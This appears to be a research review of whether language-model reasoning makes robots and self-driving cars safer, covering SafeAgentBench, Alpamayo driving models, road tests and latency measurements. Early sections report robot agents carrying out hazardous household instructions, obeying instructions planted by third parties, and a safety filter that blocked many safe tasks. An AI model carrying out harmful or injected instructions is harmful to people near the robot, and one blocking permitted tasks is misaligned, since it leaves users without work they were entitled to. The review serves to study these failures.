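A robot can also carry out an instruction perfectly when it should have refused. For *SafeAgentBench*, Yin, Pang and colleagues (2024) wrote 450 hazardous and 300 safe tasks for a simulated home. They tested nine planners, which use a language model to turn an instruction into steps such as "find vase" and "break vase". The prompts did not mention safety.

With GPT-4 as the language model, the most cautious planner refused 10% of the detailed hazardous tasks, and six of the nine planners refused almost none. Some planners also failed at safe tasks, so a low rate of completed hazards could reflect poor planning rather than caution. To separate the two, the researchers compared each planner's completion rates on safe tasks and equally difficult hazardous ones, and attributed the difference to deliberate avoidance. For a planner that completed 70% of safe tasks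 and 55% of hazardous ones, that difference would be 15 percentage points. For every planner, poor planning prevented more hazardous outcomes than refusal or deliberate avoidance did.

Planners refused dangerous instructions more often when the wording named the danger than when it had to be inferred from ordinary actions. ReAct, the most cautious planner, reasons before each action. It refused 19% of the most concrete instructions and 48% of the most abstract. "Placing eggs in the microwave and turning it on" is concrete, while "causing an explosion hazard" is more abstract.

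Yin and colleagues then tested two ways of adding reasoning. In the first, GPT-4 reasoned step by step about whether each planned action was safe and stopped the robot if it was not. This blocked some hazardous actions but also many safe tasks, and it hardly helped on long tasks. In the second, they added ReAct's reasoning to a planner called ProgPrompt. The planner's rate of refusal and avoidance barely changed, from 25% to 23%. But on 50 long tasks that came with a safety rule, such as turning the stove off within two steps, safe completion rose from 50% to 71%. Reasoning helped the planner follow a rule it had been given, much as reasoning changed GPT-4.1's decision about the cyclist only when the model was also given a list of considerations.

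Later benchmarks show a similar trade-off. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes IS-Bench, which has 161 household scenarios where risks arise during an ordinary task. Prompting the robots to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, reports that many agents notice a hazard but still don't produce a safe plan. In *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), which covers web and phone agents as well as robots, the best of 13 agents completed only 35% of tasks without a safety violation.

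Stronger models can still act unsafely when they control robots. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested GPT-6-era robot-controlling agents with harmful requests and with instructions planted by third parties. No model refused or asked for confirmation. GPT-6-Astra reached an unsafe outcome in 72% of trials at low reasoning effort and 94% at high effort. More reasoning can make an agent better at finishing a task without making it more likely to question the task.

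Asking the model a separate question before the robot acts may work better. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), another survey, describes a test that showed a model the starting images and asked whether it would carry out each instruction. The model declined all 15 hazardous instructions and none of the 15 harmless ones. With so few harmless cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 20%. The survey also notes that models that write good drone-control code often do poorly on a test of physical safety.

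### What carries over to driving

The findings about training probably carry over to cars best. CoT4AD, the driving model trained on intermediate steps, also kept most of its gain when it skipped those steps while driving. Robot arms and cars can both learn shortcuts that work only in familiar scenes, although the shortcuts differ. A car's cameras stay in fixed positions, so a moved camera matters mainly when a developer transfers a model to another vehicle, whereas the position of a parked truck can vary in ordinary driving.

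The results on refusals apply less well to driving. In SafeAgentBench, the danger is usually in the instruction, whereas a driving model receives a harmless command such as "straight" and has to find the danger in the scene. IS-Bench is closer to driving in this respect.

Cars also need faster decisions than robot arms do. The version of Chen and colleagues' model that writes out its reasoning made about one decision per second on a powerful data-centre processor. At 11 metres per second, a car would travel about 10 metres between decisions. An arm can wait while the model writes, and it can reuse old reasoning because objects on a table usually stay where they are. In *ICLR* (2026), a robot that reasoned at every eighth step did as well as one that reasoned at every step, though with only 10 attempts per version. On the road, a plan written a second ago may omit a pedestrian who has just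 stepped out. The robot tests also had no equivalent of an oncoming driver who might speed up or give way. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a reasoning agent and a faster robot model. This system took a median of 55 seconds per successful task, compared with more than two minutes for agents that controlled the robot alone.

Stopping is usually safe for a household robot, so a cautious safety filter does little harm beyond leaving a chore unfinished. A car that stops for an imagined hazard can be hit from behind or block a junction. A filter that rejects many safe actions would therefore be much more dangerous in a car.

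An arm that misses the carrot can often try again within the time limit and still succeed, but a driver who pulls out in front of an oncoming car may get no second attempt. Wu and colleagues trained their model on failed attempts so that it could learn to recover from them. The success rates are also far too low to support strong conclusions about road safety. Raising success from 44% to 66% shows that reasoning can fix common failures, but a car that already drives well needs a remedy for failures that might occur once in thousands of kilometres, and a few hundred attempts with an arm can't measure those. Skill with other robots doesn't guarantee good driving either, since the general robot-reasoning models in the KITScenes test planned worse than both Alpamayo models.

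## Evidence from real vehicles, and the cost of thinking time

Driving models have controlled cars on public roads, but the accounts of those drives don't show whether reasoning or fine-tuning prevented any crashes. Alpamayo-R1's road test produced no safety rate, and the Mercedes-Benz cars that use Nvidia's software also have a second, conventional system that guards against accidents. Researchers have measured response times much more carefully. Without special optimisation, the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo models took 0.7 to 4 seconds to produce a single plan. Faster software cut the shortest time to 0.15 seconds, with mixed effects on accuracy.

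### Alpamayo-R1's road test

Nvidia tested Alpamayo-R1 in a car on city streets. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that the car handled complex urban situations without human intervention. In the paper's example, the car slows for a red light at a junction, waits, and turns when the light changes, and the model's reasoning text matches these actions. The paper doesn't give the city, route, distance, number of trips or number of near misses.

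The missing distance matters because a short drive without an intervention is weak evidence. If a car covers 100 kilometres without one, its true intervention rate could still be as high as one every 33 kilometres, at the usual 95% confidence level. Only the reasoning version was driven on the road, so the test shows that the system runs in a car. It doesn't show that reasoning improved the driving there, although the paper concludes that the drives confirm that improvements in simulation carry over to the road.

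The paper also reports a response time of 99 milliseconds, just under its 100-millisecond limit for real-time driving. The abstract links this figure to the road tests, but the detailed account describes a benchmark on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation processor. Processing the images took 3 milliseconds, reading the whole input 17, writing 40 tokens of reasoning 70, and computing the trajectory 9. A version without reasoning took 29 milliseconds, so generating the reasoning more than tripled the response time.

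### Alpamayo 2 Super and Alpamayo 2 Edge

The Chinese news outlet TMTPost reported that Nvidia released a much larger successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, for commercial use on 4 August 2026. It has 34 billion parameters, 32 billion for reasoning and 2 billion for computing the path, and accepts video from up to seven cameras. The licence lets companies fine-tune the model and sell products based on it.

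Nvidia published these comparisons with the earlier Alpamayo 1.5. They are the developer's own results.

| Test | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the best of six paths, 1,434 difficult scenes | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |
| Reasoning about driving scenes | 0.414 | 0.433 |
| LingoQA, questions about driving videos | 74.2 | 79.2 |
| Closed-loop score, 913 simulated scenes | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

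More than tripling the model's size improved its answers to questions but hardly changed its paths. The difference in closed-loop scores is small enough to be chance. On the reasoning test, the general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502, higher than either driving model. Wagner and colleagues' independent test on German roads also showed only a modest improvement over Alpamayo 1.5.

Alpamayo 2 Super is too large to run in a car. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* describes it as a teacher for smaller models that run on Nvidia's in-vehicle chips. Nvidia's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* also suggests using it to label recordings and to check the smaller models' output. When it writes explanations for training data, it is normally given the path the car later took, so its labels can have the same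 weakness as DriveMind's.

In November 2026, Nvidia released Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model of about 2 billion parameters that is meant to run onboard the car and writes reasoning only when a scene needs it. Nvidia's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that reinforcement fine-tuning in a closed-loop simulator improved the model's simulated driving by 48.9% over the best version without that training. This supports fine-tuning, though again only in simulation, and doesn't measure the effect of reasoning. An AI-generated summary at the top of the announcement gives a response time of 160 to 190 milliseconds on DRIVE AGX Thor, Nvidia's computer for cars.

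### What runs in customers' cars

A language-based model can plan a car's path itself, advise a separate planner, train a smaller network that does the planning, or label recordings. Company announcements often leave the model's role unclear, and a published model may have no role in the company's cars. Waymo's EMMA, for example, is a research model, so its benchmark scores are not evidence about the company's robotaxis.

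The Mercedes-Benz CLA shows how hard it can be to establish reasoning's role in a real vehicle. Electrek reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, confirmed it as the first production car with the company's entire self-driving software, including Alpamayo's reasoning. The launch was planned for early 2026 in the United States, followed by Europe and Asia. The car's system is "Level 2+", which means the driver must pay attention at all times.

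However, Nvidia's *LLM Info*, a page about the Alpamayo models, calls them "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes". The page doesn't list Alpamayo 2 Edge and probably predates it. Both statements could be true if the CLA runs a smaller network that Alpamayo helped to train. They don't show whether that network writes any reasoning while the car is moving, or whether the car's path depends on that reasoning.

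Whatever its role, the model doesn't drive the CLA alone. Nvidia says an AI system does the main driving while a conventional safety system runs in parallel, adding redundancy and limiting what the car can do. According to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, Huang similarly listed Alpamayo alongside a "policy and safety evaluator", conventional driving software and a safety operating system.

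Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia plan to keep this arrangement in cars without a human driver. *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* (Soares) describes an S-Class for future robotaxi services that runs the AI and conventional systems side by side. The two companies extended their partnership in October 2026. *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* (Zurvas, 2026) reports that Alpamayo will be the driving software, with a parallel safety system again as a second layer. The announcement gave no car models or dates.

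### Why crash rates can't isolate the model

A low crash rate in such cars could come from a good driving model, a good safety system or an attentive driver. Let $m$ be the number of dangerous plans the model makes per kilometre, $s$ the share that the safety system stops, and $h$ the share of the remainder that the driver stops. If the two safeguards work independently, the crash rate is

$$c = m\,(1-s)(1-h).$$

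Suppose the model makes one dangerous plan every 1,000 kilometres, and each of two safeguards stops 95% of the dangerous plans that reach it. The car then crashes once every 400,000 kilometres. That distance would double to 800,000 kilometres if the model made half as many dangerous plans, or if the safety system stopped 97.5% of those that reach it instead of 95%, so the crash record would look the same in either case.

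In principle, a company could isolate the effect of reasoning by running two fleets with the same cars, roads and safeguards that differed only in whether the model reasoned. At the crash rate in this example, each fleet would have to drive about 19 million kilometres for an 80% chance of detecting even a halving of crashes. Isolating the effect of fine-tuning as well would require a third version of the model.

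Comparisons that companies can make more easily don't isolate the effect of the driving model. A software update often changes the model together with the safety system and the conditions in which the car may drive itself. A comparison with ordinary drivers mixes the effect of the software with differences in roads, weather and the age of the cars. Safety awards don't isolate the model either. Nvidia points to the CLA's top award from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, but it also notes that the car's AI and conventional systems overlap in sensing, planning and execution.

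Investigating a single crash could in theory reveal more, because the car may have stored the reasoning text that preceded it. The Next Web expects regulators and courts to want such explanations. But an investigator would need further tests to conclude that the text caused the crash. The interventions on ORION showed that its driving didn't follow the meaning of its text, whereas false text led Alpamayo 1.5 to hit simulated pedestrians.

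The investigator would first need records showing which system controlled the car at the time, and would then give the model the same camera images and ego history with corrected reasoning. If the model then braked, the false text probably contributed to the crash. Showing that the training was at fault would be harder because it would require a second version of the model trained on different data.

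### When a good plan comes too late

The car keeps moving while the model computes its plan. At 50 km/h, it travels 5.6 metres in 0.4 seconds, more than the length of most cars. The delay in reacting to a new hazard can be almost twice the model's response time. If a pedestrian steps out just after the cameras have taken their images, the model has to finish a plan that doesn't account for the pedestrian before it can compute one that does.

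Suppose the pedestrian is 25 metres ahead. A car that brakes at once from 50 km/h needs a deceleration of 3.9 metres per second squared to stop in time. After a delay of 0.4 seconds it needs 5.0, and after 0.72 seconds it needs 6.4. After 1.43 seconds, about twice as long, only 5 metres remain and the car can't stop in time.

Several teams have measured how long Alpamayo models take to produce one trajectory. Alpamayo 1 is another name for Alpamayo-R1.

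| Model | Processor | Time | Distance at 50 km/h | Share of time spent writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1, Nvidia's figure | RTX 6000 Pro | 0.10 s | 1.4 m | 71% |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge, Nvidia's figure | DRIVE AGX Thor | 0.16–0.19 s | 2.2–2.6 m | |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.72 s | 10 m | 38% |
| Alpamayo-R1, 10 billion parameters | RTX 3090 | 3.1 s | 43 m | 79% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Jetson Thor | 3.8 s | 52 m | |
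| Alpamayo 1 | DGX Spark | about 4 s | 56 m | roughly 27–49% |

The figures for Alpamayo 1.5 come from *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the RTX 3090 result from *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Roh, Kim and Kim, 2026), and the DGX Spark result from *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

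The 99 milliseconds Nvidia reported for Alpamayo-R1 probably doesn't apply to the 10-billion-parameter version that other researchers can download. In Nvidia's benchmark, the model generated about 570 tokens per second, while Li and colleagues measured 56 tokens per second for Alpamayo 1.5 on the same class of processor. If Nvidia used a smaller model, that would explain most of the difference, and much of its paper concerns versions with 0.5 or 3 billion parameters. Alpamayo 1.5 also had more camera images to process.

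Writing text took most of the time in Nvidia's benchmark and in Roh and colleagues' analysis. In Li and colleagues' test, it took longer than any of the other three stages but well under half of the total time. Without any text, Alpamayo 1.5 would still have needed about 0.45 seconds, during which the car travels 6 metres, so removing the reasoning would not have brought it within the 100-millisecond limit.

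### Computing the same answer faster

FlashDrive speeds up Alpamayo 1.5 without removing its reasoning. It combines general improvements in how the processor runs the model with several narrower shortcuts.

Alpamayo receives the four most recent frames from each camera. Three of them were already in the previous input, so FlashDrive reuses its earlier work on those and processes only the new one. To speed up the writing, a small network drafts eight tokens at once, and Alpamayo checks them together instead of producing them one by one. It accepts 5.6 tokens at a time on average, because its explanations are short and formulaic. FlashDrive also skips four of the eight steps that turn random noise into a path, and it stores many of the model's numbers less precisely.

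The table gives the time for one trajectory, how much of that time is spent writing, and the average error over 6.4 seconds. Each of the three middle rows adds one shortcut to the general improvements.

| Version | Total time | Writing | Error, one path | Error, best of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 717 ms | 272 ms | 1.71 m | 0.77 m |
| General improvements | 513 ms | 171 ms | 1.67 m | 0.77 m |
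| With reused images | 356 ms | 171 ms | 1.70 m | 0.79 m |
| With drafted text | 401 ms | 58 ms | 1.63 m | 0.78 m |
| With skipped path steps | 450 ms | 174 ms | 1.54 m | 0.81 m |
| All of these | 176 ms | 58 ms | 1.56 m | 0.85 m |
| All, with less precise numbers | 151 ms | 45 ms | 1.57 m | 0.84 m |

The full system is 4.7 times as fast. Its single-path error, the better guide to driving, fell by 8%, but its error rose by 10% when only the best of six paths counted. Li and colleagues suggest that the paths vary less between attempts, which would explain both changes. They call the 10% increase negligible, but Nvidia's reasoning text had improved paths by only 1.6% to 12.7% on the same kind of measure.

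Reusing the images worked only after further training. At first, it raised the single-path error from 1.72 to 2.04 metres. Retraining the part that computes the path brought the error back down to 1.73 metres, but retraining the language model instead raised it to 4.69 metres.

Li and colleagues also tested the faster model in 100 simulated scenes. Its collision rate fell from 0.19 to 0.15 and its rate of leaving the road from 0.41 to 0.32, but it was in the wrong lane more often. With so few scenes, these differences could be due to chance. They present the shorter computing time in the simulator as a cost saving, not a quicker reaction, so the test probably doesn't measure how much a real car would benefit from faster decisions.

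The time still depends on the processor. On Jetson Thor, a compact computer for robots, FlashDrive reduced it from 3.8 to 0.94 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 13 metres in that shorter time. The smaller Alpamayo 2 Edge is much faster on Nvidia's related computer for cars.

### Writing less

A car keeps moving while the model generates its reasoning. Jeon and colleagues measured about 10 tokens per second on a DGX Spark, so a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres per token. At Alpamayo 1.5's unoptimised speed on a workstation processor, the car travels 25 centimetres per token. Alpamayo 1's explanations are already short, usually between 11 and 20 tokens, although its default limit is 256. Developers could set a lower limit to guarantee a maximum delay, but Jeon and colleagues kept the default because a tight limit might damage the reasoning.

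Jeon and colleagues saved more time by having Alpamayo 1 write one explanation for all six candidate paths, instead of the separate explanation it normally writes for each. Together with faster computation of the paths, this cut the total time from 13.3 to 4.1 seconds. The error of the best path rose only from 0.725 to 0.743 metres, and the distance the car drove in simulation before its first failure hardly changed, at 137 metres compared with 132.

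Writing separate explanations improved the best path by about 2.5% here, which also gives a sense of how much Nvidia's best-of-six scoring may have favoured reasoning. An effect of that size could account for some of the smaller gains Nvidia reported in ordinary scenes, but not for the 12.7% gain in difficult ones.

A model can also save time by reasoning only in some scenes, as AutoVLA and AdaThinkDrive do. In *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a separate small network to decide when to reason. This network estimates from the image features whether the scene is complex, before the language model writes anything. The researchers tested four versions on 574 NAVSIM scenes, counting an answer as correct when both the steering and the speed decision matched the label.

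| Version | Average time | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Never reasons | 402 ms | 73.9% |
| Always reasons | 520 ms | 77.9% |
| Language model decides when to reason | 445 ms | 78.6% |
| Separate network decides when to reason | 430 ms | 80.1% |

Reasoning in every scene added 4 percentage points and 118 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.6 metres. The version with the separate network did better still and was faster, but the reported time saving is hard to explain. About three quarters of the test scenes were complex, and the network sent at least 93% of those to the reasoning mode. If reasoning adds the same amount of time in every scene, the average time should have been about 484 milliseconds.

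Even when the average delay is low, the car still waits for the reasoning in complex scenes, where a late answer is most likely to cause a crash. The network also made more mistakes in unfamiliar conditions. It wrongly classed 7% of complex scenes as simple on NAVSIM, but 25% across six sets of rare or difficult scenes. The figure was 34% in rain or snow and 39% in scenes that depended on traffic signs. Yang and colleagues did not test any of these versions in closed loop, and their model outputs the names of manoeuvres, not a path.

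Xiaomi's OneVL computes its path from internal numerical states, so there is no wait for text. In Wagner and colleagues' test, it planned worse than both Alpamayo models but better than AutoVLA, which reasons in text. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show how reasoning without words affects planning quality. Cutting OneVL's reasoning short hardly changed its score, so the internal steps may not have contributed much.

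### A slow reasoner beside a fast planner

Because reasoning is slow, another design leaves the immediate driving to a separate system. DriveVLM-Dual, for example, combines a reasoning vision-language model with a conventional driving system. The fast planner responds to every new set of images, while the language model sends advice whenever it finishes. Jeon and colleagues argue that a delay of several seconds can be acceptable for a model that gives advice, though it would be far too long for one that steers the car.

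Whether the delay is acceptable depends on how quickly the advice goes out of date. In the truck scene, the truck will probably stay parked and unloading for several minutes, but a judgement that the gap in oncoming traffic is long enough won't stay valid for that long. An oncoming car at 11 metres per second comes 34 metres closer in the 3.1 seconds that Alpamayo-R1 needed on an RTX 3090. The fast planner therefore has to judge the gap itself, just before it pulls out.

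A slow reasoner can help with a road closure or a parked vehicle that is visible well in advance. In a sudden emergency, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck, the car must brake before the reasoner's advice arrives, so safety depends on the fast planner and the braking system.
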